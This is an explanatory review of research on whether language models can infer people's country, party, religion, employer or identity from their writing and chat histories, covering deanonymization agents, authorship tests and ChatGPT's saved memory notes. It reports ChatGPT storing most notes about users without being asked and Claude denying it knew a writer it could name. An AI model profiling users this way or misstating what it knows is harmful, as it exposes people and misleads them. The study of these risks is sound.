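Most participants reworded the text, which tends to leave the clue in place. In a sample of 124 rewrites, rewording blocked the inference 37% of the time, while replacing a specific detail with a general one blocked it 67% of the time. Wang and colleagues picked the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing methods.

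Automatic rewriting has improved. In Yan and colleagues' method, TRACE, one model explains how it would infer an attribute, and another rewrites the text to remove the words the explanation relies on. The table compares TRACE's results on invented texts with those of the Azure tool on Reddit comments.

| Defense | Model guessing | Attribute | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
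| Azure masking | GPT-4 | Location | 86 | 55 |
| TRACE | GPT-4o | All eight | 71 | 34 |
| TRACE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All eight | 68 | 35 |
| TRACE | Llama 2 13B | Location | 74 | 7 |
| TRACE | Llama 2 13B | Place of birth | 84 | 15 |

The last two rows are encouraging for anyone who wants to hide their country, but they come from Llama 2, a weak model from 2023, and a stronger one might recover more. The averages for all eight attributes include sex, which a model can guess correctly half the time.

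Yan and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy with a second method, to below 5% on several open-weight models. The method adds a string of text that makes the model refuse to answer, but leaves the clues in place. This protects people against someone who asks a model to profile them. It would protect them much less against a hidden behavior, because a model can respond to a clue without stating a guess.

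Rewriting is also less practical for a question than for a social media post. Nisha could write "electricity" instead of "hydro", but she can't get a useful answer about her taxes without saying which country she pays them in.

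## How well can a model infer political or organizational affiliation?

Language models can guess an American's party moderately well. In the most favorable test on non-political writing, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time, but everyone in that test was an active partisan, and the model had dozens of comments from each person. A single tax question can show which country someone lives in without giving any hint of their party. There seems to be no published test of whether a model can infer which organization someone works for.

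### Why affiliation differs from origin

Affiliation mostly affects which subjects people bring up and what they think of them, so it leaves little trace in a request to fix a spreadsheet. Nisha chose her party and, unlike her birthplace, can change it. If she switched to Labour, she would still write "fortnight" and have a Gujarati name. Affiliation is also easier to hide than a first language, because a writer only has to avoid a few subjects rather than, potentially, change every sentence.

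Affiliation is hard to study because researchers need long texts by people whose affiliation they know. *Beyond Memorization* and similar tests mostly cover demographic attributes. *Language Models Model Us*, an online report from a research training program, also tested demographics because the data already existed, although the researchers thought that people's beliefs mattered more. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words from each of 300 dating profiles and guessed ethnicity correctly 82% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only the size of each group.

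Party is the main exception, since politicians' parties are public and many other people announce theirs online.

### From senators to Reddit users

*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) compared how accurately GPT-4, two political scientists and a group of paid crowd workers identified US senators' party from their tweets. The 500 tweets, half from each party, were posted in the two months before the 2020 election. GPT-4 was the most accurate. One tweet praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon join the highest court. GPT-4 recognized the description as Amy Coney Barrett, Donald Trump's nominee, and correctly answered Republican.

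Most earlier studies used openly ideological text, according to *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025). Senators' tweets before an election are an example of such text, since senators usually want readers to know which side they are on.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested less obvious writing. They used two groups of people:

- On Debate.org, a debating site, 1,776 users had listed themselves as Republicans and 1,735 as Democrats. Together they had posted 22,265 arguments on 23 topics, from politics to fashion.
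- On Reddit, the researchers picked 1,000 users from r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats whose comments there had not scored below zero on average. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each user but left out those two forums. They then joined each person's comments in any one forum into a single text.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, labeled one text at a time as "Republican" or "Democratic" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The most successful way to classify a person was to take a majority vote among only that person's texts with the highest confidence ratings. The table gives GPT-4o's macro F1 scores; random guessing would score 0.5.

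| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person's non-political texts, pooled | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same after stricter removal of politics | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| A person's political texts, pooled | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Llama scored 0.619 on single Debate.org texts and 0.534, barely better than chance, on single Reddit texts. GPT-4o was also only slightly better than older methods on single texts. A conventional classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.612 on the non-political Debate.org arguments, almost the same as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had no training on the task.

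The models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence. GPT-4o's F1 was around 0.5 on the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 where it was most confident. This explains why pooling helped so much on Reddit, where most texts contained little evidence. The average user had about 21 non-political texts, and the pooled prediction used only 2.4 of them.

The effect is clearer with Llama. In the stricter Reddit test, a majority vote over its predictions for all of a person's texts scored 0.502, no better than guessing, while a vote over only its most confident predictions scored 0.745. Llama probably gave a default answer for texts without clues, and those texts outnumbered the ones with clues.

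People who have written less are harder to classify. GPT-4o's pooled score on non-political Reddit text fell from 0.799 to 0.689 when Lee and colleagues compared it with conventional classifiers. That comparison apparently used only about a fifth of each person's texts at a time.

### Which subjects reveal a party

GPT-4o inferred people's party from their Debate.org arguments most accurately when the topic was politics, with an F1 score of 0.750. It was almost as accurate on religion (0.742), and scored 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. It did worse on sports, music, fashion and movies.

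The two models were more accurate on mostly the same topics, so the differences in accuracy come largely from the topics themselves. Accuracy tended to be higher on topics whose language resembled political debate, and on topics that attracted the same people as politics.

Lee and colleagues also looked at which words appeared in the texts that GPT-4o was most confident about. In discussions of health, "abortion" was associated with high confidence and "foods" with low confidence. In Reddit's car forums, "Tesla" was associated with high confidence and "car" with low confidence, and in its music forums "Taylor Swift" was associated with high confidence. Democrats mentioned Taylor Swift more often than Republicans did, but both used "abortion" about equally often, so the model must have relied on what people wrote about abortion and not just on the word.

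Some of the text labeled non-political is arguably political. GPT-4o sorted the forums by their descriptions and put r/AskLibertarians under philosophy, r/climateskeptics under science and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, so all three counted as non-political. The stricter test used a classifier to remove texts that looked political, which lowered GPT-4o's Reddit score to 0.722. That figure may still be too high, because the classifier wasn't very good at recognizing political text on Reddit (its macro F1 was 0.673) and probably left some in.

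### What a two-party test leaves out

With equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, an F1 of 0.799 means GPT-4o correctly classified roughly four people in five. The test had no independents, and the prompt didn't allow the models to answer "neither" or "unknown".

Roughly four in ten Americans call themselves independents. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 American users, of whom 280 are Republicans, 280 are Democrats and 440 are independents. A model that is right about 80% of the partisans and splits the independents evenly would label 500 people Republican:

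- 224 Republicans
- 56 Democrats
- 220 independents

The model's precision for Republicans would be 45%, even though it classified 80% of the partisans correctly. This slightly understates its accuracy, since many independents usually vote for the same party. But chatbot users also include people like Nisha, whose party doesn't exist in the United States. Labeling her "Democratic" would be wrong, even though it may sound close to "Liberal Democrat".

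The partisans in the sample were also unusually easy to classify, because all of them had either published their party or been active in a partisan forum. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, measured this effect using classifiers from before language models. Methods with reported accuracies above 90% had been tested mostly on politicians and people who stated their politics in their profiles. Accuracy fell to about 65% on users who sometimes discussed politics but didn't label themselves.

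Even those users were more political than most. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 Americans who didn't mention a party in their profiles, and only 262 met the conditions for a reliable label. GPT-4o would very likely beat 65% on those 262, but researchers can't measure its accuracy on the rest without asking them how they vote.

A British study found a similar limit. Kurnaz and Hale (2022), in *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, collected tweets by people who had shared their results from online quizzes that match voters to parties. They labeled each person left or right, with no middle category, by whether the quiz put them closer to Labour or the Conservatives. After they removed political tweets, their best classifier had an F1 of 0.70, even with up to 3,200 recent tweets per person.

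Kurnaz and Hale then let the classifier skip people it was uncertain about. This raised F1 to 0.90 but left 56% of people unclassified. At an even stricter setting, it made no mistakes but classified only 3% of people, or about four in a test set of this size.

Some of the highest scores come from information that a chatbot doesn't usually have. In *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022), Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues studied 91,000 Reddit users who had labeled their own politics in a forum for political jokes. A list of the other forums each person used, excluding the most popular political ones, predicted economic views with up to 90.6% accuracy. The text of their comments was a weaker predictor, and combining it with the list improved accuracy very little. A long history of questions to a chatbot might reveal many of the same interests as a list of forums.

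### Inferring an employer or reading its name

In the standard tests, the attribute closest to employer is occupation, which is much less specific. Khan and colleagues, for example, told their models to name a role, so "bookkeeper" would be a complete answer for Nisha.

Suppose a user asks how to record a demurrage charge (a fee for keeping a ship or container too long) in Danish kroner. A model could reasonably guess that she works in shipping and that her company has some link to Denmark. It couldn't tell which of several Danish shipping companies employs her, or rule out that she works for one of their customers.

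Research papers are a more promising case because specialists write about narrow subjects. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B the titles and abstracts of papers published after its training. For each paper, it had to choose the author from five researchers in the same field. It was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. (Twenty human researchers managed only 11%, which is worse than chance and makes them a poor yardstick.)

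Knowing who wrote a paper would usually reveal where they work, but Gloire and Mitra didn't test that, and a model doesn't normally start with a list of five candidates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that models with internet access can sometimes identify pseudonymous writers without such a list.

A model often doesn't need to infer a user's employer because the name is already in its input. Nisha might paste in an email that ends with her job title and company. A coding assistant might read files in a folder named after the company. Her employer might also run the model and name the company in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. A text search could find the name in all three cases. The prompts in Booz Allen's and Luria's tests of Chinese coding models also stated the affiliation outright.

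An organization's name in the input doesn't prove that the user works there either. Accountants and lawyers handle their clients' files, and contractors for the US military can have email addresses ending in ".mil".

### Military service in medical notes

A British project shows that a mention of an organization can often mislead. Health records in the United Kingdom have no standard marker for veterans, so Leightley, Pernet and colleagues (2020), in *The Development of the Military Service Identification Tool*, built a classifier to find them in psychiatric patients' notes. The tool isn't a language model. It learned from military words and phrases, then applied rules to reduce false positives. Its precision was 90% and its recall was 91%, but the test counted a patient as a veteran only if the notes clearly said so.

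Three years later, Leightley, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Military Service Status in Electronic Healthcare Records*, checked the tool by asking patients whether they had served. These are the results for the 146 who answered:

| | Tool said veteran | Tool said non-veteran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had served | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Had not served | 23 | 111 | 134 |
| Total | 34 | 112 | 146 |

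Recall was 92%, about the same as before, but precision was only 32%. (The paper's abstract says that 34 patients reported having served, but 34 is the number the tool flagged.) The most common causes of error were notes about relatives in the military and about help from the Salvation Army, a Christian charity. Precision may have been low partly because one flagged document was enough to label a patient a veteran, no matter how many other documents the patient had.

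A current language model would probably know that the Salvation Army isn't an army, and it should be better at telling whether a mention of service refers to the patient or the patient's father. But it would still be relying on statements about service. None of the studies above tested whether a model can recognize soldiers, veterans or civil servants who don't mention their service or job.

### Movements and religious communities

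Religion depends partly on a person's origin, which is why names revealed some Lebanese sects so well. Researchers have also tested guesses about religion and voting on people's chat and search logs. Names and dialects are weaker evidence of membership in a movement, because people join as adults and usually keep the same name and dialect.

For example, someone who asks a chatbot to explain the meditation exercises of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, may practice them. But a journalist, a worried relative or a police officer could ask the same thing. A model that labeled everyone who asked as a member would include these people too, and would miss members who use the chatbot only for recipes and homework.

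Kitchener and colleagues warn that people with democratic sympathies in authoritarian countries could reveal their views through harmless online activity. This is plausible, but their data came from people who displayed their politics beside their usernames for fun. The party studies above also relied on people who had made their views visible somewhere. People who hide a membership may also avoid subjects that would reveal it, so a model would probably infer their affiliation less accurately. This would be hard to test, because they also have good reason to hide their membership from researchers.

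## Can a model recognize the individual writer?

Some language models can name the author of a text they weren't trained on if the author has published a lot online. A model that recognizes the author can use other information it has about them, so the text needn't contain any clue to their nationality, religion or employer. In the largest test so far, the best model named the writers of 31% of long Reddit comments. It almost never succeeded with people it had no information about, a group that probably includes most chatbot users.

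Suppose Nisha had spent ten years writing a popular blog about her life. A model that recognized her from her message about the hydro bill might also recall facts that the message doesn't suggest, such as that she was born in Nairobi, is a Jain and works for a Danish shipping company. If she had published only a few restaurant reviews, the model would have to guess her background from words like "hydro" and "fortnight".

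### Kelsey Piper's drafts

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from 125 words of an unpublished column about the Ukrainian television comedy *Servant of the People*. Claude named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper had turned memory off and used Claude's incognito mode. She got the same answer through the API, which programmers use to send text directly to a model, and a friend got it on his own computer.

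A political column narrows down the possible authors, so Piper tried other kinds of writing. Claude recognized her in a school progress report, a movie review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It also recognized her in a fantasy novel, but needed about 500 words. ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the essay. Claude failed to identify friends of hers from passages they wrote when they had published little under their own names.

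Other writers soon had similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,441 words of one unpublished piece of fiction and 1,132 words of another. Claude also identified her from just 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, after she had removed some of the most specific details. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, yet Claude reliably named him from his writing. When he asked it directly, Claude said it didn't know who he was.

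Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also identified Semafor writer Tom Chivers from a passage in his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because Claude may have seen the book in training.

One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude had learned she likes to play this guessing game, and so named her whenever someone asked it to guess an author. That could explain some of her results but not McArdle's or Stevens's. Another reader found that Claude kept guessing writers listed in the reader's own saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

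People who had succeeded with Opus 4.7 reported that its successor, Opus 4.8, refused more often and guessed less accurately. One of them never got a correct answer from it. Another succeeded with 500 words from a forthcoming post. With a different text, the model guessed only after four rounds of persuasion, and its first twenty names were all wrong. These reports can't show whether Opus 4.8 had lost the ability or had only learned to avoid the question.

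The anecdotes show that recognition is possible, because a model is unlikely to name the right person by luck out of everyone who writes in English. But they are a poor guide to how common it is. The people who reported successes had all published a good deal under their own names, and people whom Claude fails to recognize have less reason to write about it.

### Agents that search for a person

Lermen and colleagues had already identified many less prominent people in February 2026 by another method, which relied mainly on what people revealed about their lives. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools over many steps, then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226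 of the 338 users (67% recall) and named the wrong person for 25 (90% precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

A larger test did without web search. It started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. A model summarized what each person had revealed about their life and work.
2. A similarity search picked the 100 accounts whose summaries were closest to each profile.
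3. One model chose the best match from these, and a stronger model checked it.
4. The researchers kept only the matches in which the stronger model was most confident.

With the cutoff set so that 99% of the matches were correct, this found 45.1% of the people. The similarity search alone found 4.4%.

People who had revealed less were much harder to find. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to link the same people's writing across different Reddit forums about movies. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

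Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News users were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, since people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding who they are. The method also needs far more information than a chatbot has when it answers one question. The agents worked from long posting histories and had either a search engine or a list of candidates certain to include the right person. An open-weight model running offline on Nisha's computer would have only her 26 words and what it learned in training.

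Chatbot companies have their users' past conversations, which are more useful and don't come with a downloaded model. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company could use them to work out who had sent an anonymous message. Users typically wrote only about 50 words per conversation. By looking for the most similar earlier conversation, the researchers correctly linked at least one conversation for up to 10% of the users in WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT-style chats, and for 50–75% of about 30 people who used coding agents. With the same settings, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file.

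### One text and no search

The closest thing to a systematic version of Piper's test is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, which appeared on December 1, 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no other writing samples and, unlike the model in Gloire and Mitra's study, no list of candidates. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person.

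| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private conference reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| New research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| New stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| New journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

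The private reviews came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and still had access to them. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models can't have memorized who wrote them. For papers, naming any one author counted as correct, which made that task easier.

The models used more than the topic to identify writers. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer of 2% of journal reviews when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% with the review itself. (Both figures exclude reviews that a detector labeled as AI-written.) Besides style, a review contains opinions and references, some of which are very revealing. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. When an AI rewrote Reddit comments to disguise the author's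 style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%, so the rewriting left much of the evidence intact.

Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that ordinary people have little to fear from this ability. The results for fiction fit that view. Fable 5.2 named the authors of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of those by writers with no profile there. On Reddit, however, it could name people who weren't famous at all, as long as they posted often:

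| Posts and comments in the same forum over a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 named the user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2 |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13 |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33 |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54 |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69 |

Whether a model recognizes a writer seems to depend on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. Desai and colleagues couldn't inspect that data, so they asked Fable 5.2 how familiar each username was, then ran the Reddit test five times. The model was right in all five runs on 93% of the comments by users it rated most familiar, but on only 0.4% (1 of 281) of the comments by users it rated as unfamiliar.

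Refusals were a poor measure of this ability. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the API. The same model can therefore seem much less capable in one program than in another, though this doesn't settle what happened to Opus 4.8. Claude Code could also make a model seem more capable than it was. In an early run, a model quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text that person had written.

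### How much of a group could this reach?

Fable 5.2 named 26% of the Reddit users at least once, but the share to expect among chatbot users is far lower. The researchers used forums where people often write long posts, and kept only comments of at least 200 words. Most people write much less in public, and their messages to chatbots are usually shorter. In the fiction test, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, although better-known writers may have written more of the long ones.

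Suppose that one in a hundred members of a national group had written as much in public as the busiest Reddit users in the table. If a model recognized 69% of them and nobody else, its recall for the whole group would be about 0.7%. That proportion of prolific writers is hypothetical and would be far too low for some groups. Most machine learning researchers, for example, have published papers, which is presumably why the models did so well on the conference reviews. A model that recognizes researchers could therefore infer many of their employers, at least when they write about their field.

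The people a model recognized would also be unusual members of their group. The best-known journalists, academics and activists in a national or religious minority have often published a great deal, so a model could recognize many of them and almost no one else in the group.

Open-weight models are further behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only one in the authorship test, correctly named the writer of about 5% of the Reddit comments, and its reported confidence was almost useless. Across all the new texts in the table, it was right 7% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%, compared with 87% for Fable 5.2. It isn't the best open-weight model, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was better at telling human writing from AI writing in the same paper, but the researchers didn't ask Kimi to name human authors. Models are also getting better at naming writers quickly, since Fable 5.2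 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named almost twice as many Reddit commenters.

Even a correct name may not reveal a person's nationality or employer. A Reddit username helps a model infer these only if the model also remembers what that user wrote about their life, which Desai and colleagues didn't test. But they found that Opus 5.5 remembered more than usernames. They gave it only a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that user's style, then separately asked it who had written them. It named the intended user for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had already recognized from real comments.

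A model that names the wrong person may still identify the right group. When Piper tested messages by a friend with little public writing, Claude guessed Piper and another member of the same private chat group, both close friends of the writer. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from those around them. A model could also mistake an unknown Kenyan poet for a famous one and still be right that the writer is Kenyan. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

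## How accurate are the guesses on people's real chat histories?

An open-weight model read the full ChatGPT histories of people from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and named the right country for 81% of them. A filter had flagged none of their messages as stating their background. The model did much worse on Pakistanis than on Indians, and more than half of its wrong guesses were the United States or Britain. Almost all the evidence on real chats comes from this one study, which used far more text than a single conversation contains. Chatbots with memory narrow that difference by carrying details from old conversations into new ones.

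### A thousand donated histories

Zaman and Garimella collected 1.24 million messages from people who exported their ChatGPT archives and filled in a survey. They dropped anyone who had sent ten messages or fewer. Then they had Llama 3.3 70B check every message for self-identification, such as "As an Indian" or "I am Christian". They excluded anyone with even one flagged message, which left 1,057 people.

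The same model then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from their side of the conversations. It guessed from the first 5% of the history, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole. It could name any country in the world. The table gives its accuracy in percent, next to the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

| Attribute | Most common answer | First 5% of history | Whole history |
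|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43 | 59 | 81 |
| Gender | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Age bracket | 40 | 43 | 52 |

The model was much more accurate than the naive guess on only one of the three attributes, country. It labeled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about programming or finance, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group.

The paper also contains higher scores, including a weighted F1 of 0.84 for age and 0.90 for gender. These come from a rule that stopped at the first correct guess, which gave the model up to twenty tries per person. When the model uses the whole history, the score falls to 0.51 for age and 0.76 for gender. The score for country hardly changes, from 0.88 to 0.86, so it is the most trustworthy of the three results.

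The results for each country vary a good deal:

| Country | Donors | Precision | Recall | Recall from the first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

(The precision for Nigeria is calculated from the paper's other figures.) The F1 of 0.86 is higher than the accuracy of 81% because guesses outside the four countries, such as calling a Nigerian "American", lower recall for the person's country without lowering precision for any country in the table.

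Among the people whose country the model guessed correctly at some point, it was already right about more than half after reading the first 5% of their history, or 50 messages for someone who has sent 1,000. This counts only the first correct guess, which the model may have changed after reading more. On average, it needed 22% of the history to first guess correctly for Pakistanis and 11% for Indians.

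Longer chat histories didn't always improve the guesses. Recall for Brazil fell from 0.94 to 0.81 as the histories grew. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but perhaps some Brazilians began in Portuguese and later wrote more in English.

Smaller open-weight models were also usually right about country. On a sample of 100 guesses, Llama 3.3 70B got 86 right, Qwen3 32B got 79, and Llama 3.1 8B got 72.

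### Why so many people became American

The model placed 98 donors in the United States, although none lived there, so its false positive rate for that country was about 9%. It wrongly placed another 15 in Britain, and these two groups account for 113 of its 200 errors.

The model wrote a short rationale for each guess. When it mistook Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, it often cited "Western-style education" or "advanced technical proficiency". It also tended to treat fluent English as a sign that the user was American when the messages contained no local currency, script or slang. Such rationales are weak evidence of how a model reaches an answer, as GPT-4's explanation of "my fist job" showed. But the errors are consistent with these rationales, since the model had the least trouble with people whose language or topics pointed to one country.

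Zaman and Garimella write that most of the misclassified Nigerians and Pakistanis went to the United States or Britain rather than to neighboring countries. For Pakistanis, this is probably wrong. The paper doesn't break the errors down by the donor's real country, but its totals allow a rough check:

- The model missed 89 Pakistanis, 51 Nigerians, 38 Brazilians and 22 Indians.
- It wrongly answered "India" about 59 times.
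- If nearly all of those 59 people were Pakistani, it labeled about two thirds of the missed Pakistanis Indian, and at most 30 or so American or British.

The model probably mistook some Pakistanis for Indians. If it had labeled every Pakistani it missed American or British, all 59 people it mistook for Indians would have been Nigerians or Brazilians, which is hard to believe. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the slow recognition of Pakistanis to confusion with India. GPT-4.1-mini made the same kind of mistake with names when it labeled Belarusians Russian and Uruguayans Argentine.

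The more likely mistake with Nigerians is to label them American or British. That would mean the model missed those who wrote fluent English about technical subjects and identified those who mentioned naira or Lagos.

The American default also appears when a model has no information about the user. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of their replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their replies to the same prompts in Chinese. Without that instruction, the English replies were often general or compared several countries. The model given the donated histories was asked to name a country, which may have pushed it toward a default in the same way.

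Changing the language doesn't fully remove the default to American answers. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages. The answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends. In the 11 languages other than English, the replies included the American answer half the time, though it was right for countries that speak those languages only 26% of the time. Training models to follow instructions made this worse. Within a language, the models also favored larger countries. In Spanish, they gave answers for Mexico and Spain too often and those for Honduras and Bolivia too rarely.

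Both studies tested what models assume about a question, not what they guess about the person asking, but the results help explain the errors in the donated histories. When a model has too few clues, it defaults to a country that is prominent in its training data, and in English that country is usually the United States. Oh and colleagues saw something similar with dialects, where models overused the labels "American" and "British".

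### What the histories gave away

The filter left in too much for Zaman and Garimella to describe their result as inference from style and topic alone. Its instructions covered age, gender, family role, religion and background but didn't mention places, so someone who asked about buses from Lahore to Islamabad could easily have passed.

The researchers ran a separate tool that finds the names of places, people and organizations, but they used it only to measure how much people disclose. Excluding everyone who had mentioned a city would have left hardly anyone. They also acknowledge that most of the correct guesses came from direct markers, such as the user's language or preparation for the JEE, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. So the 81% is a fair measure of what people reveal without introducing themselves, but it is little evidence of whether a model could guess correctly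 from their style alone.

Brazilians were the easiest to place early on because many of them wrote in Portuguese. The model never answered "Portugal". This caused no errors because nobody in the sample lived there, but the model might well have labeled a Portuguese user Brazilian. Indians, Nigerians and Pakistanis were a harder test because many people in all three countries use English.

The sample also had no Americans or Britons, so we can't tell from the study how many of them the model would recognize. The precision of 0.98 for Pakistan would not hold in a population where Pakistanis were rare.

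In one respect, the test was probably harder than real life. The people who remained after filtering were probably more guarded than most or had shorter histories, because someone who has sent thousands of messages is more likely to have sent at least one that the filter flagged.

The unfiltered messages give an idea of how much they reveal. Llama found personal information in 34.5% of them. Work, study and everyday habits were the most common subjects, but some of the less common ones matter more here:

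| Subject | Share of all messages (%) |
|---|---|
| Location and travel | 3.8 |
| Religion | 1.0 |
| Ethnicity and citizenship | 0.8 |
| Political views | 0.5 |

These figures are the share of messages that contain personal information, multiplied by the share of those messages that fall in each category. They suggest how much less a single conversation reveals than a whole history. If every message had the same 3.8% chance of revealing something about location, 32% of conversations with ten messages from the user would reveal something about it. For ethnicity and citizenship, 8% would. The real percentages are probably lower, because people tend to send several messages in a row on the same subject.

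Location made up 19% of the personal messages from Nigerians and 7% of those from Brazilians. The rate of disclosure stayed about the same from the start of the histories to the end, so people didn't seem to become more careful with experience, at least on average.

### Religion and voting in India

A smaller group of 212 Indian donors also shared their Google and YouTube histories and answered questions about their religion and their vote in the last national election. The same model guessed both from each source. These are its weighted F1 scores:

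| Source | Religion | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Google searches | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| YouTube searches | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.81 | 0.33 |

All of these scores are too high because they rely on the rule of stopping at the first correct guess. An appendix gives 0.83 instead of 0.92 for inferring religion from YouTube searches, and the lower figure is probably the score without that rule.

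The rest are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many donors belonged to each religion or voted for each party. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the donors were similar, a program that always answered "Hindu" would score 0.71, not far below ChatGPT's 0.79. If 70% of the donors had voted for the same party, always naming that party would score 0.58, about the same as the model. I wouldn't treat the voting result as evidence that the model could infer how people voted.

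Searches seem to reveal religion better than chats do because people look up prayers and rituals. One donor's YouTube searches included "namaz ka tarika" (how to perform the Muslim prayer), and another search was for the Siddha Kunjika Stotra, a Hindu hymn. The model also treated Urdu script and Pakistani television dramas as signs that someone was Muslim, which is riskier because plenty of Hindus watch Pakistani dramas.

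Guesses from chat histories were more accurate than guesses from search histories on voting, age and education. Zaman and Garimella suggest that these details come up in longer discussions of politics, school and work. Only the chat results are relevant to what a downloaded model could infer, because such a model doesn't normally see its user's searches.

### What a chatbot's memory adds

Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to keep notes about its users and refer to them in later conversations, so the model can have clues from months ago even when the current request contains none. If Nisha asks how to sort a list in Python, the model might also receive a note from an earlier chat that she lives in Toronto and keeps the books for a Danish company.

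In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes, which ChatGPT had saved about 65 users. The 65 were among 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it.

Dash and colleagues found a user request for the note in only 4% of cases, although OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some requests, especially any in German, Italian, French or Spanish. Even so, ChatGPT evidently wrote most of the notes without being asked.

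About 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, and 41% of those included a name. About 7% of all the notes contained data from the law's specially protected categories, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions and health. Most of these mentioned health, so fewer than 3% of all the notes could have been about ethnicity, religion or politics without also mentioning health. These shares are rough because GPT-4o classified the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

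A stored name could matter more than the rare note about ethnicity. In one case, ChatGPT saved a user's name after the user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, although the name wasn't in the message. A model could use the name in later conversations where the user never gave it. A distinctive name might be enough to suggest an ethnic group.

Most of the notes were accurate. GPT-4o judged that 77% of them repeated or paraphrased what the user had written, and that another 14% followed logically from it. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of these may have come from uploaded files GPT-4o couldn't see. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana.

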